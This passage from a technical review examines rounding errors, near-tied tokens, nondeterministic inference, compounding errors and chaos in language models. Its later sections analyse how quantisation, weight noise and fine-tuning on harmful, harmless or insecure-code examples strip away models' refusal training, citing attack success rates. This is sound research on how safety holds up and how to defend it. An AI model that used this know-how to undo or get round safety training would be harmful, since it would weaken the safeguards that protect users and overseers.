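Islam and colleagues measured the threshold most closely for Llama in single precision, with the prompt "The capital of France is". The threshold averaged 9 × 10⁻¹¹ over all 4,096 singular directions. It varied only about threefold between the directions they compared, although the singular values of the Jacobian ranged from 615 to almost zero. They conclude that this result contradicts classical conditioning theory.

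A much simpler program behaves in the same way. Suppose it rounds x to the nearest multiple of 0.001 and multiplies the result by 3. The exact function, 3x, has a sensitivity of 3 everywhere. Starting from x = 0.0004, the program gives these results:

| Change in x | Change in output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.00011 | 0.003 | 27 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |

The threshold here is 0.0001, the distance to the next rounding step. It would be the same if the program multiplied by 300 instead of 3, so it can't show how sensitive the function is.

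The example also shows why directions with tiny singular values are no safer at this scale. Suppose the function is 3(x + y), which does not change if x rises and y falls by the same amount. If x rises from 0.0004 to 0.0006 and y falls from 0 to -0.0002, the program rounds x up to 0.001 instead of down to 0, but still rounds y to 0, so its output jumps by 0.003. After rounding, the change no longer points in the insensitive direction.

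In a real network, every layer rounds, so a changed digit near the input can alter many later roundings. Let E be the largest total rounding error in the final hidden state. Each of the two computed outputs lies within E of the exact one, so

measured ratio ≤ exact ratio + 2E/ε

The second term grows without limit as ε shrinks, even if E is tiny. On prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, Llama's final hidden state drifted by at most about 0.0001. Dividing a drift of this size by ε gives a million when ε = 10⁻¹⁰, but only 0.001 when ε = 0.1.

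The averaging experiment supports this explanation. Islam and colleagues added random shifts of about 10⁻⁹ to both inputs, ran the model repeatedly and averaged the outputs before computing the ratio. A single run gave a ratio above 900, which is impossible for the exact function. With 10 runs the ratio fell to about 600, and with 100 it settled close to the largest singular value, 615. The simple program shows why averaging works. If x starts at a random position, a change of 0.00011 crosses a rounding step 11% of the time, so the average output change is 0.00033, exactly three times the change in x.

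The measurements are therefore consistent with conditioning theory. The thresholds come from the spacing of floating-point numbers, and the function's sensitivity reappears once the rounding errors average out. Islam and colleagues say that their observation is not a claim about the ideal condition number, which makes their later claim of a contradiction hard to defend. Their tests in other formats also fit this explanation, since the regimes moved to larger changes in bfloat16 and smaller ones in double precision.

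The paper also says that differences in floating-point arithmetic explain the failure rates of 23% and 31% that earlier work reported for two systems of cooperating AI agents. None of its experiments involves more than one agent or compares the same computation on different hardware. The rates could have many other causes, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

### Near-ties between tokens

Tiny rounding errors can change what a language model writes when the top two tokens have almost the same logit. If rounding moves each logit by at most e, it can change which token ranks first only if the margin between them is at most 2e. An input that produces an exact tie is ill-posed (see the section on margins).

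Rounding to low precision can make two slightly different logits exactly equal. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so logits of 20.01 and 20.05 both become 20. The program must then break the tie by an arbitrary rule, such as taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary. In single precision, neighbouring numbers in this range are about 0.000002 apart, so the final rounding would keep these two logits distinct. Large enough errors from earlier layers could still reverse their order.

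Islam and colleagues altered the embedding of the prompt about France until Llama's top two tokens had nearly equal logits. They tested a square grid of points around this embedding, spaced 10⁻¹⁰ apart and extending 10⁻⁸ in each direction. The computed choices of top token formed about 800 separate regions, whereas an exact smooth function would normally divide such a small square into two, with a nearly straight boundary. About 16% of neighbouring pairs of points had different top tokens. The pattern was much the same when one side of the square followed a direction with a singular value near zero, as expected if rounding determines the top token.

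The researchers created this tie by altering the embedding, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary prompts produce near-ties. Elsewhere in the study, tiny changes had little effect on the margin. For Llama on TruthfulQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the margin averaged 0.54 during the sweeps, and its lowest values averaged 0.50. The final hidden state jumped, but by far too little to change the next token.

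A margin is therefore a better warning of this kind of failure than the ratios in the millions. Recording it takes little extra computation, because the model already computes the logits. Estimating e is harder, because the worst-case bounds are far too large. Running the same prompt in two precisions and comparing the logits gives a usable estimate for that prompt, but doesn't guarantee anything about others.

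## Small differences that grow as a model writes or acts

To write each token, a language model computes logits from the text so far, picks a token and adds it to the text. Under greedy decoding it always picks the token with the highest logit, so in exact arithmetic the same prompt would always produce the same text. In practice, a rounding difference can change one token, and the model then computes every later token from different text.

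### From a near-tie to a different text

Rounding can change the top token only at a near-tie, as the previous section explained. Otherwise, two runs that round differently pick the same token and continue from the same text, although the vectors the model has stored for earlier tokens still differ slightly.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show two runs on the same question. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two outputs diverged at that word. The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a gap of 0.125 between the two words' logits, which is the spacing between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers from 16 to 32. If the logits were in that range, changing one of them by a single step would be enough to erase the gap.

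Servers are a common source of such differences. They process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size determines how the processor splits up long sums, and therefore how it rounds them. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) identifies varying server load as the main reason the same prompt gets different answers. According to Willison (2025), the post rejects the common explanation that parallel threads finish in a random order, because a typical run of a language model rarely uses operations that depend on that order.

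Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They ran each text twice by itself and once in a batch of 32. The two single-text runs agreed exactly. Batching changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 positions, and all 62 were among the 1,405 positions with a margin below 0.05. A small margin therefore identified the positions that could flip, but only 4.4% of them did.

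In a comparison of number formats on one processor, batching changed 320 top tokens in bfloat16, 45 in FP16 (a 16-bit format with three more binary digits of precision) and none in single precision. The smallest change in the margin was 8 times as large in bfloat16 as in FP16, as expected from a difference of three binary digits. The effect also depended on batch size and text length. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 altered more than half of the margins, but batches of 32 altered none. With texts of 512 tokens, no batch size had any effect, so testing only that length would miss the problem.

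Rare flips add up over a long answer. When the same researchers had a version of the model answer 256 school arithmetic problems, batching flipped 197 of about 30,500 tokens, or 0.65%. If flips are independent, the chance that an answer of the average length, 119 tokens, contains none is

(1 − 0.0065)¹¹⁹ ≈ 46%

That predicts a different text for 54% of the problems, and the observed figure was 53.8%.

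### Accuracy and length on different hardware

Yuan and colleagues tested how much such differences affect benchmark results. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two types of graphics processor (GPU), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the results for AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The accuracy columns give the standard deviation across the set-ups in percentage points. The length columns give the standard deviation of each problem's output length in tokens, averaged over the problems.

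| Model | Accuracy: bfloat16 | Accuracy: FP16 | Accuracy: single | Length: bfloat16 | Length: FP16 | Length: single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 50 | 0 |

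The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Longer texts contain more chances for a flip, and Yuan and colleagues found that the top two tokens in these models often had nearly equal probabilities. But the text lengths are not directly comparable, because they let the reasoning models write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048.

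The accuracy spread of 9.15 points is surprisingly large. Thirty independent tosses of a fair coin would give a spread of 9.13 points, and the spread here should be smaller because some problems must be easier than others. Twelve runs give only a rough estimate, though, and some set-ups may also have pushed several answers in the same direction.

The researchers also compared how much the top token's probability varied in each set-up before the texts diverged. It varied more with four GPUs than with two, more with small batches than with large ones, and slightly more on the A100 processor than on the L40S. They suggested reasons for each difference, such as that a sum can be ordered in more ways across four GPUs, but did not test them.

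### Different wording and different answers

Two different texts can both be correct. Chugh's *Batch-Invariant Kernels* describes a test in which 1,000 greedy runs produced the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so both are true. In the terms used earlier, the intended behaviour g often permits many texts, and a change from one permitted text to another is not brittleness.

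On MATH500, a collection of 500 mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in bfloat16 produced different texts on different set-ups for more than 90% of the problems, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 percentage points, or about five problems. In single precision, the texts differed for 2.2% of the problems.

However, accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change, because a problem that goes from right to wrong can cancel one that goes from wrong to right. If k answers are each right or wrong independently, like coin tosses, the number of right answers has a standard deviation of √k/2, which is about five when k is 108. The MATH500 result could therefore come from about ten answers that always change together or from more than a hundred that change independently. Telling these cases apart requires measuring how often the final answer to each problem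 flips.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in which benchmark accuracy shifted by up to 16.6 points when only the software running the model changed.

### Making the output repeatable

Single precision nearly solves the problem but doubles the memory and time needed. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to single precision just before each multiplication. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full single precision, and with it fewer than 3.4% of the MATH500 texts differed between set-ups.

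Thinking Machines instead rewrote the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the processor, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Repeated runs then produced identical text, but a task that had taken 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a faster version, with an average slowdown of 34%. In its tests of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, 50 trials gave up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt with ordinary kernels, but always a single output with the new kernels.

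Fixing the batch size is not enough to make results reproducible. *Same Request, Different Answer* found that identical requests could give different results even when sent one at a time, because a server may reuse stored results for the beginning of a prompt. Reusing them changes how many tokens the server processes at once, which changes the rounding. *CoRun* (2026) pads the work to a constant shape, so the server can still use most of the faster kernels.

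Another approach is to generate text quickly and recheck it with a repeatable computation, as Gond, Kamath and colleagues do in *LLM-42*. A related method, MarginGate, uses the margin to predict which tokens might change, and rechecks only those with small margins. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty report that it made the output of Llama-3.1-8B repeatable by rechecking 18.6% of the tokens.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to remove the near-ties by penalising small margins during training. The share of arithmetic answers whose text changed with the batch fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining flips happened at about the same margins as before, because training does not change the size of the rounding errors.

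Repeatable arithmetic does not make a model less sensitive, because a slightly different prompt can still tip a near-tie the other way.

### LeCun's argument from compounding errors

The computer scientist Yann LeCun uses the formula for the spread of flips to argue that models that write token by token are "doomed". A slide in a lecture by LeCun (2024), *Objective-Driven AI*, gives the argument, which has three premises:

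1. Every token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers.
2. This probability is the same for every token and independent of what happened at the others.
3. A text that has left the set never comes back.

The probability that a text of n tokens is correct is then (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.001, it is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated the claim in September 2025.

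The algebra is correct, and it worked well for the batch experiment above, where premise 3 was true by definition because a text that has differed once stays different. Premise 3 need not hold for errors, because a text that has gone wrong once can still reach the right answer. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption.

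The main difficulty is that it is unclear what e measures. If it counts every mistake, premise 3 is false, because a model can notice a wrong step and correct it. If it counts only mistakes that no continuation could repair, premise 3 holds, but nobody has shown that e is large or constant. The independence assumption is then unnecessary, because the probability of success is exactly the product of (1 − eₜ) over all steps, where eₜ is the chance of a fatal mistake at step t given no earlier one. If eₜ equals 0.1/t², for example, this product stays above 84% however long the text is.

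*Faith and Fate* (2023), which LeCun's slide cites in support, includes a formula that allows for recovery. Suppose a correct state goes wrong with probability ε at each step and a wrong state becomes correct again with probability c. If s is the probability of being correct, the next value is

(1 − ε)s + c(1 − s)

The probability of being correct, s, levels off at c/(c + ε), where another step leaves it unchanged. With ε = 0.001, that level is 91% if c = 0.01 and 1% if c = 0.00001. The paper considers only accidental recovery, which may be rare, but deliberate checking would raise c.

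Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes testing whether a model of this kind fits real success rates better than (1 − e)ⁿ when a program checks each step, but gives no results. If each attempt at a step fails 10% of the time and the checker catches every failure, allowing three independent attempts cuts the failure rate per step to 0.1%.

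Errors also depend on one another. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) found that models predicted the last digit of a product more accurately when the earlier digits were correct. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for such an effect but does not fit it to data. In the formula, the failure probability grows like (1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹ when earlier errors stay in the text, where c is the strength of their influence.

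For the same average error rate, this kind of dependence can leave more long texts free of errors. At a rate of 0.001 per token, a 1,000-token text contains one error on average. If errors are independent, 37% of texts have none. If they come in clusters of ten, a text contains 0.1 clusters on average, so about 90% of texts have none.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most of the risk of error comes from a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives. If a 1,000-token text has 50 key tokens with an error rate of 1% each and the rest are safe, 61% of such texts would be correct. This percentage falls more slowly than exponentially with length only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. They assume it does, but their main evidence is that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. A fixed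 share of 9% would still give exponential decay, only at a slower rate. They acknowledge that they have not fitted their model to data.

Their better evidence that collapse is avoidable comes from an experiment they cite on majority voting. Sampling several solutions to each school arithmetic problem and taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points. Differently worded solutions must have agreed on the right answer more often than on any particular wrong one. Voting cannot help when a model lacks the relevant fact and makes the same mistake every time.

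### Imitation and the square of the horizon

A similar problem arises when a program learns to act by copying an expert. For example, a program might learn to drive from recordings of a good driver. The recordings never show the car at the edge of the road, so once the program drifts there, it may fail to steer back. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the resulting errors can grow with the square of the number of steps in the task.

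The argument assumes that the program makes a mistake with probability at most ε in situations the expert would meet, and that after one mistake it may get every later step wrong. In a task of T steps, a first mistake at step t then costs at most T − t + 1 wrong steps. Adding these costs, each multiplied by ε, gives an expected total of at most

ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, this is about 5 wrong steps, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to further ones. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the total. If the program always recovered within three steps, the total would be at most 3εT, which grows only in proportion to T.

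Interactive training can teach a program to recover from its own mistakes. In Ross and Bagnell's methods, an expert starts in control and gradually hands over to the program during several rounds of training, so the program learns from situations its own actions create. They showed that this improved performance on a racing game and on Mario Bros.

A language model that learns from human text is also an imitator, but its actions are discrete tokens. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, compare discrete actions with continuous ones, such as steering angles. Existing theory shows that with discrete actions the error grows at most polynomially with the horizon, and the usual training objective for text can sometimes remove the dependence on the horizon. They prove that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially,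 even when the controlled system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out without intervention.

An imitator can make a stable system unstable. Suppose a disturbance shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step without any control, and the expert's corrections reduce that factor to 0.4. An imitator that makes corrections of the same size in the wrong direction raises the factor to 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, and after 20 steps the disturbance is over 800 times as large. Doing nothing would be safe in this example, but the proof uses two-dimensional systems where doing nothing would fail to imitate the expert, and where the demonstrations do not show which of two opposite corrections is right.

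The theorem applies to imitators whose actions vary smoothly with the situation, with at most a fixed amount of random noise. In experiments on such a system, errors grew less when the imitator committed to four or eight actions at a time. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary imitation works if the expert's demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. If the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations can avoid exponential growth of errors in general.

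### Lyapunov exponents

Chaos theory measures how quickly two nearly identical runs of a repeated process separate. If they start a tiny distance d₀ apart, their distance after t steps is roughly

d₀ e^(λt)

The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average of the natural logarithm of the gain per step. With λ = 0.05, the distance grows by about 5% at each step, so a difference of 10⁻⁷ reaches 10⁻² after ln(100,000)/0.05, or about 230 steps. A difference of 10⁻¹⁶, typical of double precision, takes about 645 steps, so extra digits delay the separation but do not prevent it. If λ is negative, the process is contracting and small differences shrink towards zero.

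The definition requires differences that can be as small as one likes, so ordinary text has the same problem here as with condition numbers.

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, avoided this by feeding back an average of token vectors, weighted by probability, instead of one chosen token. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30%, the next input is 0.7 times the vector for "yes" plus 0.3 times the vector for "no". The prompt stays fixed, and each new vector replaces the last. Small differences can then pass from step to step instead of being erased when a token is chosen.

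Near-ties also increase the gain in this loop. For two tokens whose vectors are a distance of 1 apart, the gain is the slope of the logit gap multiplied by p(1 − p)/T, where p is the probability of one token and T is the temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax. With a slope of 8 and T = 1, the gain is 2 when p is 50% and 0.08 when p is 99%.

Jones ran such loops in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Depending on the temperature and on a vector added to the model's internal state, a loop either settled into repeating text or became chaotic, with a positive exponent. Jones then ran loops of the smallest model in double precision, changing only the batch layout. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops and in 7 of 192 periodic ones. Chaotic loops separated at about the time predicted from their exponents.

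This is strong evidence that a measured sensitivity can predict divergence in a system that fits the theory. Ordinary generation differs because its context grows and it feeds back one token at a time. The result is more directly relevant to recent methods that let a model reason with averaged vectors instead of words.

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) looked for chaos in ordinary chain-of-thought text, the written working of a reasoning model. They added small random vectors to the prompt's embeddings and compared the hidden states as the model wrote. The runs separated in sudden jumps, and the distance between them stayed bounded. Attention and the feed-forward layers enlarged differences, while normalisation and the residual connections counteracted this. They concluded that language models show the hallmarks of chaos.

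Near-ties would also produce jumps, without any steady exponential growth. Suppose two runs stay 10⁻⁶ apart for 100 steps, then pick different tokens and end up 0.5 apart. Fitting an exponential to the start and end gives an exponent of 0.13. If the runs start 10⁻⁹ apart and split at the same near-tie, the fitted exponent is 0.20. A true Lyapunov exponent would not depend on the size of the starting difference, so repeating the experiment with several sizes would help distinguish the two explanations. The distance between hidden states also does not show whether the runs reached different conclusions.

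*Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2025) applies a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" to the layers of one model instead of to the steps of its writing. It reports that the model's internal vectors grow in length by about 32% per layer in the first ten layers and 8% per layer after that. This growth is not evidence of chaos, because relative differences need not grow with length.

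## Changes to the weights and the loss of safety training

So far the weights have stayed fixed while the input or the arithmetic changed. But people also change the weights of a finished model, for example by storing them in fewer bits to save memory, or by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. Either change can weaken the effects of safety training, the stage in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. If a model's sensitivity to changes in its weights were a good guide, we could use it to predict how easily the model would stop refusing these requests, and whether it would do so before losing other abilities.

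### Conditioning with respect to the weights

Fix the input and treat the logits F as a function of θ, the list of all the weights. The condition number is then

‖θ‖ ‖J_θ‖ / ‖F‖

where J_θ contains the partial derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights.

For safety, what matters is how probable the desired response remains. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, measure this by the average log-probability of the desired responses, such as refusals. They assume that the safety-trained model is already optimal by this measure, so the slope there is zero and a small weight change Δ lowers the average by about

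½ Δᵀ H Δ

H is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

A simple case shows how curvature relates to sensitivity. Suppose a model refuses with probability p and otherwise complies, and the gap between the two logits changes at rate s along some direction in weight space. The curvature of the loss in that direction is p(1 − p)s². It grows with the square of the sensitivity but, like the slope of a softmax probability, shrinks as the model becomes more confident. The loss can therefore be flat because the model is confident, even if its logits are very sensitive to the weights.

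### Random and worst-case directions

A weight change of length η increases the loss by at most ½λη², where λ is the largest curvature in any direction. Springer and colleagues show that for a change in a random direction, the average increase follows the same formula, with λ replaced by the average curvature over all n directions. Suppose a model has 10,000 weights and the loss has curvature 100 in one direction and 0 in all the others. A change of length 1 increases the loss by 50 in the sharp direction, but by only 0.005 on average in a random direction. A random change must be 100 times as long to increase the loss by 50 on average.

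Random changes to the weights also understate the slope. As with changes to the input, a random direction's component along the gradient is typically 1/√n of its length, or about one part in 84,000 for a model with 7 billion weights. A model can therefore change little under random noise and still change quickly under a small update in a well-chosen direction.

Fine-tuning is not random, but one might hope that an update for an unrelated task would also be nearly perpendicular to the few directions that matter for safety. Springer and colleagues prove that this may not last. If the curvature of the new task's loss bends the path towards a sensitive direction with acceleration γ, the weights have moved γt²/2 in that direction after time t. With curvature λ there, the loss of safety is

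½λ(γt²/2)² = λγ²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time multiplies this by 16, so safety could seem unaffected and then fail quickly. The result describes early training and requires a nonzero γ, which must be shown for each task.

### Safety basins and the VISAGE score

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) shifted the weights of four chat models (7 or 8 billion weights each) in random directions, scaling each direction so that a step of α = 0.1 changed every layer's weights by 10% of their norm. At each step they tested the model on 80 harmful requests from AdvBench and recorded the attack success rate, the share of requests that the model did not refuse. The rate stayed low for small steps and then rose almost vertically. They called the region where it stayed low a safety basin. The basin was wider for the 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA2 than for the 7-billion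 version.

A gradual change in the logits could produce the steep edge. Noise could shrink the margin in favour of refusing, and the model would stop refusing only once the margin was gone.

Their VISAGE score summarises the basin as the average of

100 − (attack success rate at α)

over steps α between −0.5 and 0.5, leaving out any step where the rate is 100%. Because of this omission, the score mainly measures the basin's depth. A model that refuses everything up to α = 0.1 and nothing beyond it would score 100, and so would a model whose edge is at 0.4. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and leave measures of width to future work.

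They proposed using the score to predict the risk from fine-tuning, and tested this by fine-tuning two models on harmful examples. The table gives attack success rates on all 520 AdvBench requests.

| Model | VISAGE | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 85.3 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.3 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

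The model with the higher score stayed slightly safer, but chance alone would rank two models correctly half the time, and the attack success rates before fine-tuning give the same ranking. (The paper elsewhere gives Vicuna's score as 77.4, which does not change the order.) Both models lost most of their refusals, so a wide basin under random noise gave little protection against a directed change. Adding 100 safe examples to the 100 harmful ones kept LLaMA2's attack success rate at 0.2%.

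The score also depends on the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. With the same weights, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 scored 74 with its default system prompt and 21 without one.

Adding random noise to the weights can even make a model safer. Some prompts that attackers had optimised against LLaMA2 and Vicuna stopped working after a slight change to the weights. Peng and colleagues suggest adding noise before each response as a simple defence, but note that attackers could optimise against several noisy copies at once.

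### Basins for other abilities

Peng and colleagues concluded that basins are unique to safety, because LLaMA2's scores on three MMLU subjects changed gradually under the same kind of noise. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to scoring. Scores based on the probability of the right answer change smoothly, whereas a model either refuses or doesn't. When Chen and colleagues had models write out answers and marked each one right or wrong, general knowledge, mathematics and coding had basins too.

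On this more comparable scale, models did not generally lose safety before other abilities. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the safety basin was about as wide as the general-knowledge basin, and the coding basin was narrower than both. The safety basin was much narrower than the general-knowledge basin only in an 8-billion-weight Mistral model.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score stayed perfect until the noise exceeded a standard deviation of 0.001 per weight, while the scores for mathematics and general knowledge were unchanged up to 0.0015. The difference is small, and a single failed refusal is enough to end a perfect score. The coding score fell from 88% to 80% at 0.003 and to zero at 0.006. The paper's estimates of how much noise the safety basin tolerates range from 0.001 to 0.03, partly because the definitions differ, so the estimates are comparable only within one test.

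Inside the basin, the wording of a response can change. Chen and colleagues gave one harmful request to Qwen2.5-7B and nine noisy copies of the model, always taking the most probable token. The wording varied, but every response was a refusal.

### Quantisation and noise

Quantisation stores numbers in fewer bits. With 4 bits, each weight in a group can take only 16 values, so the rounding error is far larger than in the formats discussed earlier. This error is not random, but it is not designed to affect safety.

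In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both safety and ability under quantisation, weight noise and activation noise. They tested safety with harmful requests from HarmBench and judged the responses in three ways: with HarmBench's own classifier, with a safety classifier called Llama Guard, and by searching for stock refusal phrases. They measured ability as average accuracy over 11 tasks.

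The choice of judge matters most when a model is badly damaged. Reducing both weights and activations to 4 bits left Qwen2-7B almost unable to predict text. Its attack success rate was 100% according to the phrase search, 72% according to Llama Guard and 0% according to the HarmBench classifier. A model that writes nonsense no longer refuses harmful requests, but it does not help with them either. The same problem affects the outer parts of Peng and colleagues' basins, where LLaMA2's output was also nonsense.

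The table puts losses of safety and ability on a common scale so that they can be compared. The safety columns give the fall in the share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B did not fulfil, as a percentage of the original share. The ability column gives the fall in accuracy from the original 67.8%, scaled so that 100% means a fall to 31.3%, the accuracy of the ruined Qwen2 model.

| Change to Llama-3-8B | Safety lost (HarmBench) | Safety lost (Llama Guard) | Ability lost |
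|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 12% | 11% | 7% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 17% | 31% | 32% |
| Weakest weight noise | 4% | 3% | 8% |
| Strongest weight noise | 7% | 15% | 22% |
| Weakest activation noise | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| Strongest activation noise | 14% | 59% | 44% |

Using 4-bit weights was the only change that reduced safety more than ability according to both judges. Measuring the loss of ability against a floor of zero instead of 31.3% would roughly halve the figures in the last column. Llama Guard's scores would then show a greater loss of safety than ability under all the stronger changes, but the HarmBench classifier's scores would still show no such pattern. The result for 4-bit weights also did not hold for Qwen2-7B, whose attack success rate fell slightly, from 29.7% to 27.7%, while its accuracy fell from 68.4% to 66.2%.

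Liu and colleagues also tried to make refusals more robust. After 100 steps of ordinary safety training, they ran 10 steps of zeroth-order refinement. Each step measures the loss with a small random change v added to the weights and again with v subtracted, then moves the weights along v towards the lower loss. This favours weights that remain safe under noise.

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary training. With 4-bit weights, it cut the HarmBench attack success rate on Llama-3-8B from 21.0% to 9.0%, and refining the layers judged most sensitive did not change the rate. With 4-bit weights and activations, ordinary training cut the rate from 25.7% to 14.7%, and refining those layers cut it to 12.3%.

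Part of the effect of refinement may be due to chance in how the weights round. Three versions that refined different layers were practically identical before quantisation, each with an attack success rate of 7.0%. With 4-bit weights, their rates were 9.0%, 11.3% and 13.7%. Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to the choice of layers, but repeating the refinement with different random changes would show how much the rates vary by chance.

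### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Chen and colleagues set the radius of Qwen2.5-7B's safety basin at about 250, which is the length of a noise vector with a standard deviation of 0.003 on each of 7 billion weights (0.003 × √(7 billion)). Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, moved the weights by at most 3.1, and a short run on harmful examples moved them by only 0.07. They conclude that common fine-tuning stays within the basin and therefore preserves earlier abilities.

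But the radius applies to random directions. Safety collapsed quickly along the direction of the harmful fine-tuning, while the other abilities survived. The basins were narrower and sharper along the Alpaca direction than under random noise. They resembled the random-noise basins along the direction to an official variant of the model, which its developers had trained on similar data. When Chen and colleagues searched for the worst direction, every ability collapsed at the smallest step they tested.

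Safety can also be lost first when the training examples contain no harmful requests. Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning a model on code with hidden security flaws made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Chen and colleagues moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B along the gradient for such code and, separately, along the gradient for secure code. The model kept its general knowledge equally well in both directions, but it stopped refusing harmful requests much sooner in the insecure-code direction.

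They also prove a guarantee that covers every direction. If one adds noise of standard deviation σ to each weight, the average score of the noisy model changes by at most

‖Δ‖ / (√(2π) σ)

when the weights move by Δ. With σ = 0.003, a move of 0.0075 could already take the score from 1 to 0. A sharper version of the bound does little better, and even the run that moved the weights by 0.07 lies well outside it. The noise has length σ√n, but the guarantee only covers distances comparable to σ, so the factor of 84,000 separates the two.

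Chen and colleagues argue that random noise gives an upper limit on the damage from benign fine-tuning, and that training a model to withstand noise should therefore reduce forgetting. They tested this on a language model with 127 million weights, using a method called GO that adds random noise to the weights during training. They compared GO with SAM, which trains against approximately the worst nearby weight change, and with continuous dropout, which adds noise to the activations. The table gives each model's loss on its original kind of text, so lower is better. The fine-tuning used C4, another collection of web text, and moved the weights a hundredth as far as the noise did.

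| Training method | Original loss | After noise | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.05 | 7.41 | 8.53 |
| SAM, weak | 3.06 | 6.62 | 8.64 |
| SAM, strong | 3.08 | 5.01 | 8.26 |
| Continuous dropout, weak | 3.06 | 4.97 | 10.42 |
| Continuous dropout, strong | 3.23 | 3.72 | 7.60 |
| GO | 3.11 | 3.52 | 6.69 |

GO reduced forgetting. But fine-tuning damaged every model more than noise a hundred times as large, so the damage from noise is not an upper limit on the damage from fine-tuning at equal distances. Resistance to noise also didn't reliably predict forgetting. The model trained with weak continuous dropout was more resistant to noise than the ordinarily trained model, yet it forgot the most. When the weights had moved less than half as far, strong SAM forgot slightly less than GO, perhaps because SAM trains against directed changes.

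### Harmless examples and the curvature of safety

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest case of safety failing before ability. Models that had refused almost every harmful request had attack success rates of up to 85.7% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. A model trained to answer science questions lost only about 10% of its accuracy after comparable fine-tuning. The two figures come from different models, but scaling is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

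Before safety training, the sharpest directions accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals, compared with 27% for science answers. This fits the idea that safety depends on a few directions. But refusals tend to repeat the same phrases more than science answers do, so refusals may have similar gradients simply because the target texts are similar.

Safety training made the loss for refusals about 100 times flatter in most layers, but this low curvature at the safety-trained weights did not guarantee that refusals would survive fine-tuning.

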